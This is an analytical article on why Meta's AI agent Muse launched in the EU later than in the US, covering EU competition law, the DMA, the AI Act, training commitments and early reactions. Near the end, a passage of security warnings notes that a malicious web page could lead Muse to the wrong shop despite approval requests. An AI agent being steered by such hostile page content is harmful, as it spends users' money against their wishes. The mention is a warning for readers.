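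This point is fair for OpenAI, which can afford to pay, but less so for a small company like Luzia's developer. Ribera answered that the order only returned Meta to terms it had chosen itself. She also pointed out that half the complainants were American, so the order was hard to describe as protection for European companies.

The legal dispute depends partly on Meta having withdrawn access it had already given. A dominant company that has never opened its system to competitors can usually keep it closed, unless those competitors cannot compete without it. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that an authority can prove an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access. Even so, the law firm expected the main case to depend on whether AI companies need WhatsApp or merely find it useful. These companies can also reach people through their own apps and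 websites, which is probably Meta's best argument.

One precedent favours Meta. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. The court suspended them within a few months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the measures.

The Commission published the full text of the WhatsApp decision on 20 October, while Europeans were waiting for Muse. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three arguments that the Commission rejected:

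- AI companies did not need access to WhatsApp.
- Technical pressure on WhatsApp's systems justified excluding them.
- The fee had restored meaningful access.

The technical argument had become harder to believe in March, when Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee, since a chatbot sends as many messages whether or not its provider pays. Meta could reply that the fee would pay for more servers or discourage heavy use, but then it could have charged one from the start instead of banning the assistants.

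That publication was the latest known step in the case when Muse reached the EU. The Commission had not announced a final decision, and no court is known to have suspended the order, which lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. How well Meta complied is less clear. After the five days had passed, Steptoe noted that nobody had publicly confirmed the return of free access.

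### What the WhatsApp case meant for Muse

The order gives competitors access to WhatsApp but does not remove Meta's own products from it. PPC Land made this point in June, when Meta was launching a customer-service agent for businesses on WhatsApp. Meta could therefore add Muse, as long as rival assistants could use the Business API on the old terms.

Muse still made the case more sensitive. It gave Meta a second assistant on WhatsApp, which could also make purchases, and Meta hoped to take a fee on them. If Muse had a button at the top of everyone's chat list while competitors had to persuade people to add a contact, the Commission might treat that as further evidence of an abuse. Ribera had already accused Meta of apparently using WhatsApp's reach to benefit its own assistant. Meta's lawyers therefore had good reason to examine how Muse would appear in WhatsApp in Europe.

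Italy's original proposal could have restricted Meta more than the Commission's order. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, it would have stopped Meta from changing WhatsApp in ways that "amplify the presence of Meta AI" and harm competitors. It is debatable whether Muse counts as Meta AI for this purpose, and uncertain whether the final Italian order kept the clause. The Muse app was in the Italian App Store on 7 December, so the order did not keep it out of Italy.

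The case may have affected the WhatsApp version of Muse, but it is a weak explanation for the rest of the delay. Muse also has a website and its own app, which Meta could have offered in the EU in September while it worked out what to do about WhatsApp. The order took effect in June and was still in force when Muse arrived, so Meta was not waiting for it to end.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is the only competition regulator known to have influenced Muse's terms before a launch, but its talks with Meta were about consumer law, which it also enforces. According to Radar Digital, the CMA didn't formally approve Muse and could still intervene later. In the EU, national authorities enforce most consumer law, and none is known to have had similar talks with Meta.

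### The DMA and a reel saved on Instagram

The Commission did not use the DMA in the WhatsApp case because none of the duties on the DMA's fixed list applied. The list requires Meta to open WhatsApp to competing messaging services, but it does not mention AI assistants on the Business API. A different rule, on data, matters most for Muse.

Article 5(2) requires a gatekeeper to get consent before combining personal data from its services or using data from a designated service in another one. The consent must meet the GDPR's standard. Meta cannot rely instead on its contract with the user or on its legitimate interests, two grounds that the GDPR would often allow.

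Suppose Anna has saved an Instagram reel showing a green coat in a Milan shop and asks Muse to find the coat in her size. Meta's EU announcement gave a similar example, finding fashion from saved Reels. Instagram is a designated service and Muse is another Meta service. Muse has to look up what Anna saved on Instagram and use it for a different purpose. If it then stores the fact that she likes green coats alongside the clothes sizes it found in her email, it has combined the two sets of data.

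Meta has to offer Anna a specific choice before Muse uses her Instagram data, even though she wants Muse to see the reel. She must be able to refuse without getting a worse service in other respects. A Connector for Instagram could meet these requirements if it is off until she turns it on and she can understand what it does. If she refuses, Muse could still look for the coat from a photo or a description.

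Unprompted suggestions, such as a shopping list based on a saved recipe video, are more difficult because in the EU Muse cannot look through a person's saved videos for ideas until that person agrees. Under the DMA, Meta also cannot repeat a refused request for the same purpose within a year. An agent that suggested connecting Instagram every time it seemed helpful could quickly break that limit.

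Meta already had a way to ask for this kind of consent. Meta's DMA compliance report (2026) describes the Accounts Center, a settings page where people in the EU can link their Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp accounts. Meta has their consent to combine the data only if they link the accounts. Meta could adapt this for Muse, but it would still have to write new choice screens, stop data from moving when people decline, and make the agent work properly without that data.

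The report dates from March 2026, before Muse was publicly released. Its list of "other services" that need a choice under Article 5(2) contained only Facebook's games and dating features, although Meta had been offering Meta AI in the EU for a year.

### Meta's argument that AI training is different

Meta had argued in 2025 that Article 5(2) did not apply to data in its AI models. At a public workshop on its DMA compliance, the company's lawyers said that Meta removes identifying details, aggregates the data and breaks it into tokens before training, so the data is no longer personal when it enters the model. They added that a model learns from examples and does not store them like a database. Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop* objects that models sometimes memorise personal data and repeat it when given the right prompt.

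The Cologne court that let Meta train on Europeans' public posts in 2025 accepted a related argument in its preliminary assessment. It found that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not count as combining them under the DMA, because Meta was not matching up individual people's data.

Whatever its merits for training, this argument doesn't apply to the green coat example. Muse needs data on which reels Anna saved, and it is useful to her because it connects them with other information about her life. A company can't describe that data as anonymous, so Article 5(2) covers personal agents much more clearly than the models behind them.

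### The €200 million fine

Meta had already been fined €200 million under Article 5(2) in April 2025, over the choice it had introduced in November 2023 between paying and accepting personalised advertising.

Under that model, Meta offered no equivalent version that used less of people's data, so they could not freely consent (Munch (2025), in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The fine covered only the period from March 2024, when Meta's duties began, to November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalised ads.

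Meta appealed in July 2025. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice, in the 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, had allowed it to charge a fee, and that the Commission had ignored this. Meta still says in its compliance report that the less personalised ads go well beyond what the DMA requires.

It nevertheless made further concessions to the Commission. In December 2025, the Commission acknowledged Meta's undertaking to offer users an effective choice between the two kinds of advertising (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*). Meta began showing new choice screens in January 2026 and planned to make them impossible to dismiss from March.

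Meta resisted for so long because of the money at stake. At the 2025 workshop, its lawyers said that less personalised ads used almost 90% less personal data and led to 70% fewer of the purchases and other actions advertisers wanted on Meta's own services. Muse carried no advertising, so Meta had less to lose from asking its users properly. But the same test applies to Muse, and it would invite the same complaint if it worked badly for anyone who refused to share their Instagram data.

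### Is Muse a core platform service?

Muse was not one of Meta's "core platform services", the DMA's term for services that the Commission has designated. Vegvari noted this on the day Muse reached the EU.

Muse could become a designated core platform service under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DMA lists ten kinds of core platform service, including virtual assistants, meaning software that handles a person's requests and, in doing so, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. That describes Muse well, but the service must also be an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and the company's position must be secure. The DMA presumes the first if the service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and at least 10,000 business users a year, and the second if it has those numbers for three financial years.

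On 7 December Muse had no official users in the EU. At the North American rate it would have 13 million, well short of the DMA's threshold of 45 million. The business threshold may be even harder to meet. For a virtual assistant, the DMA counts developers who make their software available through it, so companies that build Connectors would probably count, but not every shop whose website Muse visits.

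A service can lose its designation if it has too few business users. The Commission designated Facebook Marketplace in 2023, over Meta's objection that it was a place for private individuals to sell things to each other. In April 2025 the Commission removed it from the list because it had fewer than 10,000 business users. The EU's General Court annulled the original designation on 3 June 2026. In the same judgment, it upheld the designation of Messenger, which Meta had argued was only a part of Facebook (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026)).

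The Messenger ruling makes it unlikely that Muse already counts as part of WhatsApp, because Muse, like Messenger, has its own app. The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds after a market investigation, but the investigation usually takes about a year, and the company then has six months to comply.

The Commission is not known to have said whether it wants to designate Muse. Its spokesperson, Regnier, confirmed only that Meta had told the Commission about the launch. That message may not have been about the DMA, since the Commission enforces several laws that apply to Meta.

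Meta did not have to worry about Muse being designated in the autumn anyway. Article 5(2) already covered Muse because Instagram was designated, and the rule applies to data that moves from Instagram to any other Meta service. Designating Muse would add duties, such as letting other companies' software work with it. Apple blamed similar duties for withholding Siri AI, but those applied because Apple controlled the iPhone's operating system, and Meta had no equivalent.

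### Did the DMA delay the launch?

The DMA has no approval procedure for new products. A company can launch first and defend itself later, as Meta did with its paid subscription, which the Commission took more than a year to investigate. Meta does tell the Commission about some launches beforehand. In its March report, Meta said it had "previewed" the advertisements it was about to introduce in the EU in two parts of WhatsApp, Channels and Status. Regnier's confirmation about Muse therefore probably reflects a routine.

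Meta announced those advertisements for the rest of the world in June 2025 and brought them to the EU about nine months later, with what it called "carefully designed choice flows". This suggests that fitting a product to Article 5(2) can take Meta months, although Meta was also discussing the advertisements with the DPC, which may explain some of the delay.

The DMA probably meant some weeks of work on consent screens and data separation for Muse. Meta could have saved most of that time by launching without a link to Instagram or Facebook, but Muse would have lost one of its few advantages over agents from companies without a social network. It is not known whether Meta weighed this trade-off.

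Countries without the DMA also waited. Most accounts of the rollout omit Mexico, but Radar Digital lists it among the places that had Muse by 26 November. The agent was still officially limited to the United States and Canada in early October, so Mexicans waited at least a month. The Mexican launch also weakens the explanation that translation caused the delay, because Meta presumably had Muse working in Spanish before launching it in Spain.

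### What the AI Act required

Of the three laws, the AI Act is the most obviously about products like Muse, but it is also the hardest to connect with the delay. The July 2026 amendments moved several of its starting dates.

| Duty | Applies from | Bearing on Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Booking, buying and reading mail are not among them |
| Documentation and copyright policy for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applied to the model behind Muse |
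| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Applied |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Applied from the day of launch |
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Not yet in force |
| Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | Not yet in force |

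The AI Act's most demanding rules, on high-risk uses, were therefore not in force during the 90 days. They would have had little relevance to using Muse to find a hotel or a coat anyway, but they might matter later if companies used it to choose between job applicants.

The AI Act's duties on models were in force. The law treats a company's model as being on the EU market if the company builds it into a product it offers there. Besides the documentation and copyright policy, Meta therefore had to publish a summary of the content it had used for training. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 took almost four times that many, but newer models can achieve more with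 less computing power, so it is an imperfect guide to their capabilities.

Meta may have met these duties before it launched Muse anywhere. Muse Spark already powered Meta AI in April 2026. If that included the European version, Meta needed the paperwork months before the agent existed. Newer models in the autumn would have required updated paperwork, but a company can prepare that while it develops the model.

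### The code Meta would not sign

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the rules for general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

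Refusing to sign the code did not exempt Meta from the law or stop it from offering models in the EU. Signatories can point to the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show this in another way, and the Commission warned that they might face more requests for information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model makers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be about $6 billion, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

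Meta could reasonably have been more careful with a new model that autumn than a year earlier, because refusing to sign the code had left it with a less predictable way to prove compliance just as the Commission gained the power to punish failures. But this is speculation about what its lawyers thought. The Commission is not known to have asked Meta for anything about Muse under the AI Act, and Meta AI, which stayed in the EU throughout, would have faced the same uncertainty.

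### Telling people that Muse is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the maker of an AI system that deals directly with people to design it so that they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. It is obvious to Anna, who downloaded Muse, but may not be obvious to the people Muse contacts for her.

If Muse drafts an email to Bruno and Anna approves it, the message is much like one she wrote with a spell checker. But Meta also advertised Muse as a way to sell a car for a better price. If Muse haggles with a buyer over ten messages while Anna is asleep, the buyer should know that they are dealing with an AI. Many cases fall in between, such as an agent that answers invitations with Anna's general permission.

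Deciding where to draw that line takes some legal work, but the technical solution can be just a sentence at the start of a message. Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it is harder, especially in text, where a hidden mark can disappear when somebody copies or edits the words. The AI Act exempts tools that help with ordinary editing or do not substantially change what the user wrote. Muse might not qualify when it composes an email from a short instruction.

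The grace period for marking AI-generated content ended on 2 December, five days before Muse arrived, but the timing is almost certainly a coincidence. Only systems on the market before August qualified for the grace period, so Muse would have had to mark its output from the first day whether it launched in September or in December. The only legal benefit of waiting was more time to build the feature, and Meta needed some way of marking content for Meta AI too.

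## What did EU users get on 7 December, and how did it differ from the American version?

EU users got nearly the same Muse as Americans, with local shops and travel companies added. The difference that best explains the delay may be the terms on model training. In Germany, Meta promised not to train its models on emails and Instagram direct messages, and it is not known to have promised Americans the same.

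As in the United States, Muse was for adults only and worked on iOS, Android, the web and WhatsApp. Users had to link WhatsApp to Muse once before using it there, according to Hesse, who covered the German launch. Support for Meta's AI glasses was due in the coming months. Americans also had to wait for it. Begeek's *Muse, l’IA de Meta qui peut envoyer des mails* (2026) described it as coming soon two days after the American launch.

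Besides a chat window, the French app had a personalised news feed, suggested activities and a to-do list, according to Cattafesta (2026) in *Muse débarque en France*, which also mentioned an Apple Watch version. Users needed a Meta account. They could type or dictate a request, or call the agent, according to Roques (2026) in *Télécharger Muse from Meta gratuitement*.

### Prices, languages and countries

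Meta described Muse as free for most everyday tasks, with optional subscriptions. But its German announcement gave neither prices nor usage limits, as Hesse pointed out. American subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month at launch, and the free tier there allowed 100 million tokens a week. Meta may have used the same figures in the EU, but no euro price is known from the first day. A lower free limit in the EU would be easy to overlook, but a European might reach it halfway through comparing hotels, when an American could continue.

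Schock noted that Meta didn't publish a list of languages or countries either. The app was in French in the French App Store. In a separate announcement for Germany, Meta promised to add real-time spoken conversations in German later, with a choice of voices, so Germans could presumably type to Muse in German but not yet talk to it.

Support for smaller languages is harder to trace. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) reported that the app had appeared in Romania and Germany, but not whether Muse supported Hungarian or was available in the Hungarian app store.

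The missing German voice mode weakens the idea that translation delayed the launch. Meta released Muse in the EU's most populous country with part of the German version unfinished, so perhaps it could have done so earlier. But text matters more than voice, and Meta may have needed the extra weeks to get the approval requests and legal terms right.

### Local shops and payments

Hesse named nine partners for the German launch, including the price-comparison site idealo, the hotel-search site trivago, the car-hire company SIXT, the electronics retailer MediaMarktSaturn, the classified-ads site Kleinanzeigen, and the long-distance bus and train operator Flix. Muse was supposed to work especially well on their websites, and Meta planned to develop more features with them. France had its own long list of partners (Jonniaux, 2026, *Muse, l'agent IA de Meta, arrive en France*).

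These partnerships are much better evidence of local preparation than the Christmas markets in Meta's announcement. Negotiating with the companies and testing Muse on their sites takes time in any country, which supports the ordinary explanation for at least part of the wait. But the partnerships don't show when the negotiations ended, and Meta could have signed most of the deals in October and then waited for something else.

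Hesse also asked how the partnerships affect what Muse recommends. If Anna asked for the cheapest television, she would want to know whether MediaMarktSaturn got an advantage over a shop that has no agreement with Meta. Nothing suggests that Muse favours partners, but Meta hopes to earn a fee on purchases, so it would have a reason to steer people towards shops where Muse can complete the sale.

In Germany, Muse could pay through Link or PayPal. With PayPal, it could use the customer's balance and linked bank accounts, and PayPal's usual buyer protection covered eligible purchases. The American version launched with Link, and Meta promised to add Shop Pay. Meta may also have added PayPal there by December, in which case PayPal support was not unique to Europe.

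It is also unclear whether Link's American cover for price drops and returns extended to the EU. Europeans need it less for goods, because EU law lets people return most things they buy online within 14 days, but that right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for fixed dates. If Muse ordered the wrong green coat, Anna could send it back, but if it booked her friends into a hotel with no lift, she would depend on the hotel's cancellation terms.

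### The two versions compared

The American column below gives the latest information for each row. The information on prices, payments and training dates from the September launch, and Meta may have changed those terms by December.

| | European Union, 7 December | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook, Spotify and others; full list unknown | Gmail and many others, including work tools such as Dropbox and QuickBooks |
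| Payments | Link and PayPal (Germany) | Link; PayPal unknown |
| Purchase protection | PayPal's usual terms; Link's cover unknown | Link's cover for price drops and returns |
| Instagram and Facebook | Users can connect both accounts | Muse can use saved Instagram videos; consent steps unknown |
| Spaces | Yes | Yes |
| Mac app | Yes (France) | Yes, at first with a waitlist |
| Subscription prices | Unknown | $20 or $100 a month |
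| Muse Confidential VM | No release known | Promised for 2026; no release known |
| Training on emails and direct messages | Meta promised not to (Germany) | Unknown |
| Training on special category data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training on other interactions | Users can switch it off | On by default; users can switch it off |

Meta made no obvious cuts to Muse for its EU release, although it had reduced Meta AI to a text-only chatbot when it launched there. Spaces was available from the first day. Cattafesta reported that the Mac app was also available and could work with the files and programs on the computer.

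Meta also kept the link to Instagram, the feature most exposed to the DMA, and mentioned clothes from saved Reels in the opening lines of its EU announcement. The DMA could still have delayed the release, because it requires people to agree before Meta uses their Instagram data this way. If Europeans had to make a separate choice on the consent screen before Muse could see their saved Reels and Americans did not, Meta must have built something for the EU. If both saw the same screen, the DMA probably required little extra work.

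The first German reports described the same kind of virtual machine that Americans got in September. A Europe-only release of the Confidential VM would have been an important difference, because it would stop Meta from reading what is on a user's machine. Meta made the same promise not to use conversations for advertising. Europeans still had to take Meta's word for its privacy claims, which Schock cautioned nobody had yet checked independently.

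### What Meta promised about training

According to Hesse, Meta *grundsätzlich* excludes private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages, from training. In everyday German, the word often means "categorically", but German lawyers use it for a rule that allows exceptions. It may also be Hesse's word rather than Meta's, so it is weak evidence of whether Meta makes exceptions.

The promise matches the commitments on private communications that the DPC had announced three days earlier. This is the best evidence that Meta was one of the companies that had planned such training and dropped it, but it isn't proof, because a company that had never planned to train on people's mail could make the same promise without changing its plans.

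Users could switch training off for everything else. That wording suggests that training was on by default, as it was in the United States. Bruno's email would then stay out of Meta's training data, but anything Anna typed about his illness could still go in. It is unknown whether Meta filtered out such details, or whether it was one of the companies that had promised the DPC to leave special category data out of training.

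If Meta's American terms of 7 December still allowed it to train on emails, the exclusion would be a change that Meta made for Europe, and the DPC's objection would be the obvious cause. That would strongly support the data-protection explanation, at least for the content of the launch. It would support it less strongly for the timing, because Meta might have been able to make the change in a week. If Meta had already promised British users the same thing on 24 November, the exclusion would have been ready two weeks before the EU launch and could not explain the last part of the wait.

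If the American version also excluded mail from training, the data-protection explanation for the delay would lose its best evidence from the product itself. It would still be possible, because companies sometimes make a change for one regulator and then apply it everywhere to avoid running two systems. But a simpler explanation would also fit, that Meta never meant to train on mail and opened the EU when it had enough servers and partners.

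Meta could have made some changes for regulators that users would not see, such as keeping European data for a shorter time or writing a better impact assessment. The close resemblance between the two versions is therefore good evidence that Meta did not redesign Muse for Europe, but only weak evidence that EU law required no work.

### First tests and reactions

Numerama published its French test of Muse at 15:00, the same minute as Meta's announcement, so the journalist must have used Muse before it officially opened in France, presumably with Meta's help. In the test, *Meta lance Muse en France*, Lellouche (2026) described an assistant that messages its user and operates apps for them. Lellouche thought Muse had several advantages over its competitors, including access to a person's mail, iMessage and WhatsApp without Connectors.

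Muse probably gets access to iMessage through the Mac app. Apple doesn't offer outside companies a general way to read iMessages from a server, but a program on someone's Mac can read them if the owner allows it. This kind of access is harder to limit. Someone who connects Gmail can let Muse read mail but not send it, whereas permission to use a whole computer may cover much more. Bruno's text messages could then reach Muse as easily as his emails. Meta's promise on training should cover them as private messages, although Hesse's only examples were emails and Instagram messages.

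An early test by one journalist can show what Muse can do, but not how often it books the wrong train or misses an important email. Benchmark scores don't help much either, because a model can do well on them and still struggle with a badly designed booking form. Schock cited 52 points for Muse Spark on an index run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That score appears to be for the version Meta released in the spring, and Meta had updated the model several times since.

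The first reactions in the press were mostly wary. Cattafesta joked that the great day had come for readers who had always dreamed of giving Meta their bank card and access to their mailbox. Jonniaux also mentioned the bank card, in the headline. The Irish Times' *Would you let Meta’s new AI agent book your summer holiday?* (2026) found that "trust issues remain". Roques wrote that the agent had revived a debate about trust because it needs access to personal data, including mail, calendars, payments and health.

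According to Meta, Muse has no access to the user's card number, so it can't leak it, but it could still buy the wrong thing. Rhein-Zeitung's *Reisen buchen, Mails schreiben* (2026) reported that security experts warned against the assistant even though it requests approval before important actions. An approval request doesn't help if the user fails to notice that a malicious web page has led Muse to the wrong shop.

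In September, before any European could officially use Muse, Begeek had called trust its main obstacle, so the mood had changed little in three months. The promise on training didn't remove the objection, because many people are uncomfortable with Meta's software reading their mail at all.

Schock saw a particular risk in WhatsApp, because people are less cautious about giving access to an agent inside a familiar app. The advice was to connect few services, leave approval requests on and check the training setting. This is sensible, but an agent with very little access is also much less useful.

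### What the wait cost

EU users went without Muse for three months, including the Black Friday sales. They waited only about a month longer than Americans for Spaces, which had reached the US by early November. They also avoided the first weeks of a new product that had access to people's mail and money, which some may have counted as a benefit.

Meta probably lost little income from the delay. mobiFlip's *Muse* (2026), citing Meta's quarterly results in October, reported that Muse had more than 10 million users and that over a quarter of them had a shopping budget above $200. If the EU had gained 13 million users, in line with the rate in North America, and a quarter of them had each spent $200 through Muse, their purchases would have totalled $650 million. With a fee of 1%, which is only a guess, Meta would have earned $6.5 million, about what the whole company took in every 17 minutes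 in 2025.

Waiting also saved Meta some money, because serving each free user takes computing power. mobiFlip reported that Meta's priorities for Muse in October were growth and lower AI costs. Subscriptions would have brought in more money, but nobody outside the company knows how many people subscribe.

The greater harm to Meta was the time the delay gave competitors. Someone who has connected a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account to one agent, and taught it their habits, has little reason to start again with another. OpenAI began offering its personal assistant, dots, to adult ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers in Germany on 3 December, according to mobiFlip. Lellouche noted that dots also reached France a few days before Muse. X's agent, Grok Bot, was probably in use in the EU by mid-November, when the Irish regulator objected to how X trained on the material the agent gathered.

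OpenAI launched dots only four days before Muse and released it gradually to paying customers, whereas anyone over 18 could try Muse for free. Meta can't have lost many users in that time. Both companies released their personal agents in Germany within a week, and the DPC published its statement on agents between the two launches. The DPC has dealt with OpenAI's AI products before, so both companies may have been waiting for the same talks to finish. Neither company has said so, however, and early December is an obvious time to launch an agent that can do people's Christmas shopping.
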